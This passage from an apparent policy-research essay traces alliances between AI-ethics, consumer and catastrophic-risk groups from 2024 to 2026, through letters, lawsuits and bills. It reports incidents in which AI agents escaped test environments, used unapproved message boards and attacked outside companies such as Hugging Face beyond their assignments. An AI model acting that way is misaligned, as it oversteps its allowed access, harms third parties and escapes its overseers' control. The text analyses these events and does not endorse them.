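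The signatories linked agents to ordinary consumers in a single paragraph. They wrote that leading AI companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust by "releasing products that endanger users" and had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They concluded that such companies cannot write the rules that protect the public. The signatories did not say which products they meant, but a parent could read the word as including chatbots like the one Adam Raine used.

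This argument is much stronger when applied to companies than to machines. If a company has put growth ahead of safety in a product that everyone can see, there is little reason to trust it with a research model that almost nobody outside can inspect. METR's investigation supports this, because even a cooperative company decided what the outsiders could examine. The argument is weak when applied to machines, because a chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager and an agent that attacks another company while trying to pass a test fail in different ways and harm different people.

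Parts of the letter overstate the evidence. The signatories described a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents", but each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of Claude working alone. They also described AI models "committing cybersecurity crimes", although no court had ruled on any of the cases and a model cannot be a defendant. METR found that hundreds of agents can organise themselves to do something their developer never asked for. This makes an existential risk more plausible but not "clear", because the agents were trying to pass a test.

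### Why consumer groups accepted the language of catastrophe

In earlier campaigns, catastrophic-risk groups had mostly adopted other people's descriptions of harm. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes in terms that women's and children's groups already used. The 2025 letter against the moratorium, which Encode helped to lead, cited reports about sexual harassment in schools and Meta's chatbots. As late as February 2026, the Future of Life Institute signed a letter against preemption, again published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, alongside ParentsSOS and foundations named after children. In September, groups that had worked for years on defective products and children's media adopted the catastrophic-risk groups' language instead, signing a sentence about risks to humanity.

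The break-ins probably made this easier because nobody had to accept a forecast. In 2023 the case for catastrophe depended on predictions about future systems. By September 2026 several companies had confirmed that their models had attacked outsiders, and Anthropic had called its own models' behaviour misaligned. A consumer group that would have hesitated to endorse Bostrom's arguments could rely on a company's admission. The word "plausibly" also helped, since it let signatories take extinction seriously without predicting it.

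Child-safety groups had also made many of the same demands before. Common Sense Media had fought for independent audits in California for more than a year, Tech Oversight had withdrawn its support from SB 243 partly because the audit requirement was removed, and most of the child-safety movement wanted state laws left in place. These groups also had a practical reason to join, because a frontier AI bill was the most likely vehicle for preemption that autumn and could have overridden their own state laws.

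For these reasons, the signatures don't prove that Consumer Reports or Common Cause now ranks extinction among its main concerns. They are still significant because groups with no history in AI safety signed even though the September organisers had put the most divisive claim in the second paragraph. The organisers could easily have avoided the subject of extinction by writing about hacking and national security, as the leaders of the campaign against the moratorium had avoided it in 2025.

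### Who did not sign

None of the best-known AI ethics research institutes signed. DAIR, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data & Society are all missing from the list, as are the ACLU, EFF and the women's groups from the deepfake campaign. Among catastrophic-risk groups, ControlAI did not sign.

The organisers may not have asked the research institutes, but the institutes do not generally avoid joint letters. DAIR had signed Public Citizen's letter about Grok in February, and Data & Society signed another letter to Thune, which the advertising watchdog Check My Ads has published. Common Cause, Common Sense Media and Demand Progress Action signed both that letter and the September one.

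Disagreement with the letter's opening claim is a better explanation, at least for DAIR. Gebru was still calling claims of existential risk overblown in October, after all the disclosures. Someone with that view could accept every demand in the letter but not the reason for them. The September coalition therefore joined catastrophic-risk advocates with consumer, child-safety and democracy groups, but did not resolve the quarrel of 2023.

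### Negligence, publicity or a warning

Gebru's position fits the view that the break-ins were a failure of companies, which state officials and security specialists set out most fully. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes 15 states that jointly blamed OpenAI for running an experimental model without adequate safeguards or oversight. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argued that the Hugging Face breach was more about containment than about an attacker, and that the outcome still depends on long-established security practices. Anthropic partly agrees. It believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned.

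AI ethics researchers have long objected to language that blames machines for human decisions, and much in this case supports them. People at OpenAI turned off safeguards, and people gave the agents tasks that had no solution. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. Negligence explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked an outside target.

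A second group of sceptics suspected the companies of seeking publicity. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta joked that Anthropic wanted to look better at hacking than OpenAI. A colleague argued that neither company's hacks would have happened without prompting, and that it was unclear whether the models were escaping on their own. In The Intercept, Lennard made a broader charge of distraction.

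The publicity theory explains little of what happened. Hugging Face announced the break-in before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and OpenAI's admission led to investigations of the company and a lawsuit against it. The point about prompting is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Anthropic's models were told to break into something and attacked the wrong target, mistakenly or deliberately, while OpenAI's agents had no assignment that involved Hugging Face. Companies can still use a real incident for their own purposes. Anthropic cites its break-ins as a reason to slow the development of frontier AI through a coordinated agreement, and a critic may fairly ask who would write the terms.

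Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was among those who saw a warning. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* gives her personal view that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. The lawmakers behind three state frontier AI laws used the same phrase in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), and feared for digital infrastructure if researchers could not reliably stop models from going rogue. The evidence supports both this reading and the charge of negligence. Companies ran dangerous tests carelessly, and their models did things that no careful tester would have expected. The September signatories implicitly relied on both claims.

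### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who had supported AB 1064, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Bonta alleges unfair competition, under a law that also prohibits fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

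Bonta had opened an investigation in September. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, they support the signatories' complaint that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

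The suit treats a loss of control over AI, the central fear of catastrophic-risk advocates, as a matter of ordinary consumer-protection law. Bonta has to show only that OpenAI acted unfairly or misled people and created a public hazard, not that anyone risked extinction. The fines are small. At $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, 80 violations would cost $400,000, although a court might count violations differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The court orders he seeks, which would change how the company works, probably matter more.

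OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the state was singling it out for something that "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The claim is largely true. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. But if every company has the problem, that is a reason for rules that bind them all, which the September signatories had asked for.

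### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the letter's demands, using the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

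| Demand in the September letter | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards set by government | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet government standards |
| Independent evaluation | By independent verification organisations | By independent verification organisations | By government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external use |
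| States free to go further | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act does not meet the signatories' first demand. It does now meet their demand on state laws. The July version would have overridden some of those laws, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, noted. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July version with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised bill.

The SAFE AI Act most closely resembles the letter, and its sponsors argue for it in similar terms. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies, and calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Both phrases were common in Washington by then, so the similarity does not show that the letter influenced the bill.

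Under these bills, a licence required before release would not have covered OpenAI's prototype in July, because the company never intended to release it. A requirement to test models before internal use would apply earlier, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so more testing could add to the danger if companies did it as badly. A binding standard for containing models under test would have been more useful, and the SAFE AI Act seems best suited to provide one. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties such as Hugging Face. The signatories had not asked for liability, although victims' groups and the Future of Life Institute had both wanted it for deepfakes.

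The draft also goes further than the letter on the pace of development. It would let regulators require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research. That power appeals chiefly to catastrophic-risk advocates, and signing the letter in September did not commit Consumer Reports and Common Cause to supporting it.

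The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills, and Congress had passed none of them by early December.

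## Campaigns with no incident behind them

Consumer and child-safety groups signed a sentence about risks to humanity two months after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, but two earlier campaigns are a reason to be cautious about crediting the attack. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier AI, and the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 both dealt with mostly future dangers, and no single harm set off either one.

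### What SB 1047 required and who sponsored it

State Senator Scott Wiener aimed SB 1047 at the next generation of very large models. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 computing operations to train, as well as modified versions on which another company had spent $10 million or more. Utah's HB 286 later used the same computing threshold.

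The bill aimed to stop such models from causing "critical harms", including cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down fully and promptly, according to the requirements quoted by Digital Trends. The developer would also have had to send its safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold it liable if a model under its direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and, much as ControlAI had proposed for deepfakes, placed duties on companies that supplied the computing power.

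A California State Assembly committee thought critics exaggerated the bill's restrictions. The bill created no licensing system, banned no model for its size, and did not require a permanent kill switch in models that programmers downloaded. It prohibited the use of a model only where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage.

Three organisations sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which focuses on catastrophic risk; Encode Justice; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality and had no background in AI safety.

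### Allies from the deepfake campaign

In September 2024, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women (NOW) wrote to Governor Newsom asking him to sign the bill. Both belonged to the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) describes their letters and a third from Fund Her, which helps elect progressive women.

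SAG-AFTRA, Fund Her and NOW all wrote about catastrophe. SAG-AFTRA mentioned cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons. Fund Her warned of a race to build "the first independent thinking AI", after which it would be too late for safeguards. NOW relied on the warnings of AI experts and argued that the dangers would fall disproportionately on women and other vulnerable groups. All three wrote before Consumer Reports and Common Cause signed comparable language in 2026, so groups from outside AI safety were willing to use such language before the break-ins.

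They did have an earlier grievance about deepfakes, though. SAG-AFTRA told Newsom that it knew the dangers of AI "all too well" because its members had suffered from deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, had supported bans on non-consensual deepfakes and saw SB 1047 as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable. Bear Atwood, also of NOW, linked the bill to online abuse in Phan (2024), *Dreamforce highlights future of artificial intelligence*, arguing that women are the first to suffer its most invasive forms. SB 1047 would not have directly addressed such abuse.

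So an alliance formed over deepfakes carried over to SB 1047, a bill about something else. The organisers already knew one another, since the Center for AI Safety had helped with the deepfake letter of February 2024 and Encode Justice belonged to the same campaign as NOW and SAG-AFTRA. The Future of Life Institute had signed Accountable Tech's letter on deepfakes and democracy, and Accountable Tech sponsored a petition for SB 1047 that drew more than 7,000 names. The deepfake campaign was only part of the reason, because actors had been fighting over digital replicas since their 2023 strike. Two of the campaign's partners, Equality Now and Plan International, are not among the supporters the bill's sponsors named.

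*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a release by the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, lists a wide range of supporters. They include unions of service workers, food workers and ironworkers, the group Parents Together, the Latino Community Foundation, more than 180 artists, over 70 academics and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. The list does not name DAIR, the AI Now Institute or the Algorithmic Justice League, but it ends with "and more", so any of them may still have supported the bill.

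Some groups added demands of their own. NAVA (2024), an association of voice actors, published a joint letter asking Newsom to sign SB 1047 together with AB 2013, a bill that required developers to disclose the data used to train their models. Voice actors want to know whether a company has trained a model on their recordings. Newsom signed AB 2013.

### The opponents

The opposition was just as mixed. It included Google, Meta and OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and the Democrats Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna. After winning amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk supported the bill. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) correctly concludes that the split did not follow the traditional dividing lines, although its table wrongly lists OpenAI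 as a supporter.

Opponents predicted that companies would leave California, that China would catch up, and that the bill would devastate open-source development. According to a letter to the Assembly's speaker, published by House Science Committee Democrats, openness lets small firms compete with large ones, and a law that made developers wary of sharing their models could entrench the leading companies. The letter also cites a 2023 statistical analysis as having debunked claims about "emergent" abilities, those that appear unexpectedly as models grow. If capabilities arrive gradually, there is less reason to legislate before anyone has seen the danger.

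Not all women's organisations agreed with NOW. NAWBO-CA (2024), which represents women who own businesses in California, asked the Assembly to vote no because its members might use AI and fail to meet the certification requirements. This seems mistaken, at least about direct duties, because a shop or an accountancy firm that uses a chatbot has not spent the $10 million on modifying one that would trigger those duties.

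### The veto and SB 53

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024), and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main objection was that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He preferred to ask whether a system works in a high-risk setting, takes part in critical decisions or uses sensitive data. AI ethics researchers also tend to classify systems by their effects on people.

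In the message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted any rules to rest on empirical evidence. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days, including some on deepfakes. Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The message does read that way, but the demand for evidence was a real difficulty for the sponsors, who could offer expert forecasts and tests of what models can do but could not point to anyone who had been harmed.

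Victims would not necessarily have saved SB 1047, since the breadth of a bill predicts Newsom's decisions better than whether it has a tragedy behind it. A year after vetoing SB 1047, he vetoed AB 1064, which had the deaths of two teenagers behind it, on the ground that it was too broad. In the same weeks he signed SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, which had no incident behind it.

SB 53 requires much less. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, its main provisions make AI companies disclose their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and set up a way to report critical safety incidents. It does not require developers to have a shutdown capability. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had also sponsored the vetoed bill, sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project, and Anthropic endorsed it. The core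 of the coalition stayed together after the veto by accepting disclosure in place of the stricter duties.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, nine days after Newsom's decisions on the chatbot bills, the Future of Life Institute released its 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

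In its 2023 pause letter, the institute had asked laboratories to stop training their next models immediately. The new demand was more drastic but less immediate, since it would not affect ordinary AI products.

The Statement had about 800 signatures at launch, more than 15,000 by that evening and almost 65,000 around the end of the month. In July 2026 it had 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate abuses. So nearly all the growth happened while the Statement was in the news. The total is more than twice that of the pause letter and over 40 times that of the deepfake letter.

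The main novelty was the range of signatories. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* lists Prince Harry and Meghan, Trump ally Steve Bannon, conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It attributes Bannon's and Beck's inclusion to an attempt to reach President Trump's movement. The religious signatories included Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump adviser, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

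They signed for different reasons, which the institute collected in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote about extinction, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, wrote about human rights and inequality. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the actor who later went to Utah to support HB 286, asked whether AI needed to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and sell advertising, a complaint about products that already exist. The preamble was broad enough to cover all their concerns. It listed economic obsolescence and losses of freedom, civil liberties and dignity before national security and "even potential human extinction".

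The institute also released a poll. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, whose publisher receives money from the institute, reports that 30% of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, another 34% wanted proof of safety and control first, and 5% favoured unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed on this basis that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. His figure appears to count everyone who did not choose unregulated development, including people with no view. The fairer figure is the 64% who chose either of the first two options.

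### A demand without details

The signatories disagreed about whether they had asked for a ban. Russell said their request was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another academic who signed called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban in an article republished by Asia Times.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought this vagueness made the Statement counterproductive. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball thought somebody would build superintelligence anyway without worldwide coordination, and that such coordination would require a global authority with frightening power. He was especially troubled by the condition that scientists first agree on safety, because he did not see how the research needed to reach agreement could continue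 under a ban.

Tegmark replied that campaigners against child labour were right to demand its abolition before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* adds that the wording of a law can wait until there is the political will to pass one. This is a fair answer to the charge that the Statement is not a bill. It does not answer Ball's point about enforcement, because a country can ban child labour on its own, but a superintelligence built abroad would affect everyone. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, denies that Ball's two outcomes are the only ones, but does not describe a third in any detail.

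Leaving the matter open made it easier to get Bannon and Rice to sign the same statement. The 2024 deepfake letter had worked similarly, and its supporters' differences began to matter once Congress had to choose who would be liable.

### Where the AI ethics researchers stood

The institute's announcement and newsletter together name dozens of supporters, but not Gebru, Bender, Mitchell or Buolamwini. Any of them could be among the 71,390 names. But the institute highlighted Bannon and Rice, so it would probably have mentioned a "Stochastic Parrots" author too.

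The Statement did win support from people who campaign against present harms. One signatory, Tristan Harris, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which opposed OpenAI's ballot measure the following spring. Ekō's 5,000 supporters also came from a group without roots in AI safety.

AI ethics researchers published little about the Statement, so their reasons have to be inferred from their writing on superintelligence in general. A month before the launch, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticised longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should outweigh present concerns. A longtermist may care more about slightly lowering the probability of extinction than about building a hospital. AlgorithmWatch, which studies how automated systems affect people, also objected to the habit of treating superintelligence as inevitable, and quoted OpenAI's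 Sam Altman as an example.

The signatories could have agreed with the second objection, since people who call for a ban on something don't think it is inevitable. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors had also argued in 2023 that the race to build larger models was a series of choices. On this point, AlgorithmWatch disagrees more with Altman than with the Future of Life Institute.

Other critics repeated the charge that warnings of catastrophe are a distraction. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, and Shoshana Zuboff, known for her work on surveillance by technology companies, argued throughout 2025 that talk of an imminent superintelligent takeover draws regulators' attention away from the concentration of economic and computing power. The Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*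 (2026) reports that Bender made a similar argument in May 2026, saying that AI companies use frightening claims about their products to hide environmental damage and exploited labour.

This criticism fits the extinction statement of May 2023 better than it fits the Statement on Superintelligence. The chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson called it "openly regulatory interference". Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers about the 2025 Statement but did not expect them to sign, according to CBS News. A prohibition would outlaw what several of them say they are building. Whittaker and Zuboff's version of the criticism is harder to answer, because even a sincere campaign can take up a regulator's time.

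Distrust of the organiser probably also played a part. In a December 2025 post, Gebru accused the Future of Life Institute of gaslighting its critics and recasting itself as a group of "concerned citizens". The source is a brief Blockchain News summary, *Timnit Gebru Flags Future of Life Institute's 'Attacks on Twitter' Email*, and the post was about a mass email and the 2023 pause campaign, not the Statement. Still, someone who thinks this of an organisation is unlikely to sign its letters, whatever they contain.

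### How much an incident adds

Campaigners can assemble a broad coalition without an incident of their own. Ironworkers, feminists and AI researchers all supported SB 1047, and the Statement drew support from a wider range of American politics than any campaign that followed a scandal or a death. But incidents still helped both campaigns, because people already angered by one product needed less persuading about the next. SAG-AFTRA and NOW came to SB 1047 with deepfakes in mind, and Gordon-Levitt was thinking partly of what chatbots do to children when he signed the Statement.

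AI ethics researchers were harder to win over than actors, unions, bishops' advisers or television hosts, with or without an incident. DAIR signed a letter about Grok, but no catastrophic-risk group did, and the leading institutes did not sign the September 2026 letter even after the break-ins. The clearest exception is Buolamwini, who signed the deepfake letter. It concerned a harm she had already been fighting, and she could sign it without accepting any prediction about superintelligence. One signature is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the reasons her colleagues gave for not joining, since they mostly objected to the prediction and to the people making it.

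## Which features of an incident let both sides describe it alike

Seven features of these cases might explain who joined them: whether the victims are identifiable people, whether anyone blames them for what happened, whether the harm has already occurred, whether campaigners can point to a company's decision, whether the two sides have a use for the same remedy, whether they face the same opponent, and whether people can join without agreeing on what AI will become. The table covers the incidents and disputes of 2024 to 2026, two campaigns that no incident prompted, and the 2023 pause letter, which failed to unite the sides.

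| Case | Identifiable victims | Victims no one blames | Harm already done | Company decision | Remedy useful to both | Common opponent | No forecast needed | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | No | – | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Catastrophic-risk advocates; the AI ethics researchers it cited refused |
| Sexual deepfakes, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Future of Life Institute and ControlAI with women's and children's groups; Buolamwini |
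| SB 1047, 2024 | No | – | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode with unions and women's groups |
| Teenagers' deaths and AB 1064, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Child-safety groups with Encode |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | No | – | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Future of Life Institute with religious, political and media figures |
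| Preemption, 2025–2026 | No | – | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Child-safety, consumer and labour groups with various AI safety groups; two AI ethics institutes in June 2026 |
| Grok, 2025–2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Consumer, women's and child-safety groups; Encode, the Midas Project and DAIR on separate letters |
| Agent break-ins, 2026 | Companies only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In July but not September | Future of Life Institute and Encode with consumer groups; climate groups in July, child-safety groups in September |

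A remedy counts as useful to both sides only if groups on each side had sought something similar before or gave their own reasons for wanting it. Counting every remedy that both sides endorsed would make the test circular.

### Victims are neither enough nor necessary

The Grok case shows that blameless victims are not enough, since no group concerned mainly with catastrophe signed any of the three joint demands.

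The break-ins drew a wide response even though they had no sympathetic individual victim. On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, more than 40 organisations asked Congress to investigate. The Future of Life Institute and Encode signed Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) alongside climate groups, the Black Voters Matter Fund and the Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network. The signatories described the incident in terms that both AI ethics researchers and catastrophic-risk advocates could accept. They wrote that it "arose from decisions OpenAI made" and pointed out that OpenAI had designed the test environment, set the objectives and controlled the safeguards.

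A company decision therefore made the break-ins easier to describe in shared terms, but it cannot explain the difference from Grok, because the Consumer Federation of America had blamed deliberate choices at xAI in much the same way. A common opponent does not explain much either, since campaigners had one, at least in part, in every case in the table. An alliance may need a common opponent, but on this evidence having one does not predict which alliances form.

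Whether there are victims still affects who leads a campaign. Women's groups, child-safety groups and bereaved parents were central to the deepfake and chatbot campaigns, whereas safety organisations led the campaign for SB 1047, which involved no victims.

### Remedies and forecasts

The deepfake campaign of 2024 and the Grok letters of 2026 are the closest comparison, because both concerned sexual images of people who had not consented. The Future of Life Institute helped lead the 2024 campaign, which sought a new duty on developers, but signed none of the Grok letters, which sought no such duty. The institute's involvement matches the remedy sought better than it matches anything about the victims.

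Organisers can also write a remedy to suit more than one purpose. In August 2026, EPIC published a letter supporting the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would stop companies from training models on children's personal data but still let them use it to test for safety risks and address them (EPIC, 2026). This would give privacy groups the restriction they want without taking away data that safety researchers need for testing. The bill would also let states pass stronger rules, which nearly every coalition against preemption wanted.

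The Statement on Superintelligence is the main exception. Campaigners against present harms signed it, although a ban on superintelligence does little for someone whose photograph a classmate has altered. But signing a 30-word statement takes an individual almost no effort, while an organisation that sponsors a bill has to use money and political favours. The remedy probably matters more for campaigns that require such work.

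Avoiding forecasts seems to matter mostly to AI ethics researchers, since the National Organization for Women, SAG-AFTRA and Consumer Reports all signed texts that contained one. Buolamwini could sign the deepfake letter without accepting a forecast, as could the signatories of an 18 June 2026 letter against the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that would have frozen state rules on AI development for three years.

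The June letter in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) has more than 130 signatories. They include the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two of the best-known institutes in AI ethics, as well as Free Press Action, trade unions, Common Sense Media and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The Alliance for Secure AI, which warns of the dangers of advanced AI, also signed. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and Encode did not, so whether the letter united the two sides depends on how one classifies the Alliance. Still, no other letter against preemption came as close to uniting AI ethics researchers with people who fear advanced AI.

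Leaving out a forecast of extinction is not enough to get both sides to sign a letter. The July letter about Hugging Face made no claim about extinction, but AI Now and Data & Society did not sign it. The signatory closest to an AI ethics organisation was Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems. The institutes may have cared more about state laws than about a hacked company, or perhaps nobody asked them to sign.

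### Frame bridging

The June signatories had to explain why people worried about bioweapons and people worried about biased loans should oppose the same bill. Supporters called the bill narrow because states could still regulate how companies deploy AI, just not how they develop it. The signatories replied that this distinction fails in practice. If a state forbids a model to help anyone build a bioweapon, the company has to change how it trains the model, which is part of development. They said the same of rules against models that produce child sexual abuse material and algorithms that refuse loans on the basis of race. A company could therefore challenge almost any state rule on how AI must behave.

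Sociologists call this frame bridging. Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, studied how movements win people over, drawing on fieldwork with two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. Bridging links compatible frames that nobody has yet connected. It requires less of people than the other processes they describe, in which a movement sharpens its message, stretches it to cover new concerns or replaces it. Someone who cares about racial discrimination can oppose the bill without changing how much they care about discrimination or bioweapons.

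The June argument is strongest for weapons, because once a model has learned how to make one, filters added later may fail. It is weaker for loans, because a state could regulate deployment by requiring a bank to check its decisions for bias or stop using the model. The signatories wrote that industry was "already running the play", but the remark they quoted in support came from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, not from an AI company.

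Four months earlier, other campaigners had united the two sides in a simpler way. Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter on 4 February 2026, which coincided with the 30th anniversary of Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Parents' groups had long argued that this protection left families without recourse when social media hurt their children. The signatories called preemption a new shield for the same industry. The Future of Life Institute and ParentsSOS could both sign because the comparison turned an argument about legislative powers into one about companies escaping responsibility.

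A group can list two concerns together without connecting them. In October, Gold (2026) reported in *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* that the group's main goals were to prevent catastrophic risk, let states pass their own laws, protect people from digital fakes, and promote design that helps users. Those goals would suit a broad membership, but to count as a bridge in the full sense, the programme would also need a reason why someone who wants one goal should want the others.

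### Incompletely theorised agreement

The 2024 deepfake letter noted that signers might have different reasons for supporting it, and its organisers did not try to connect those reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on an outcome without settling the theory behind it. For example, two judges may agree that a defendant should win but disagree about what the law is for.

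*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes that people with near-term and long-term concerns about AI can work together when their disagreement is hard to resolve in the time available and both groups want to address an urgent practical problem. The dispute about whether AI will escape human control clearly meets the first condition. An incident can supply the urgent problem, which may be its main contribution. The fake images of Taylor Swift, for example, gave both groups a reason to act that month without settling any question about superintelligence.

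The signatories of the first Grok letters gave a reason that many of them did not share. Axios (2025) reported that more than 30 groups, most of them opposed to many of President Trump's policies, asked the government to stop using Grok because it broke his executive order against "woke AI". They could ask the government to enforce the order without supporting it themselves.

Stix and Maas suggested four areas for cooperation: caution in publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protecting people from manipulation by opaque systems. The deepfake campaign partly fits under disinformation, and the chatbot bills partly fit under manipulation. Their general point about cooperation has held up better than this list. They did not foresee that sexual abuse and children's safety would draw more organisations than disinformation, or that defending state laws would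 become a cause in itself.

They also warned that such agreements can break when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out their limits. The parties can also settle on a vague principle instead of a policy, and so look united without being able to act. The Statement on Superintelligence comes close to this, since its signatories could not agree on whether they had asked for a ban. The September 2026 letter does better, because mandatory independent evaluation is specific enough to check a bill against.

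### Problems that researchers share

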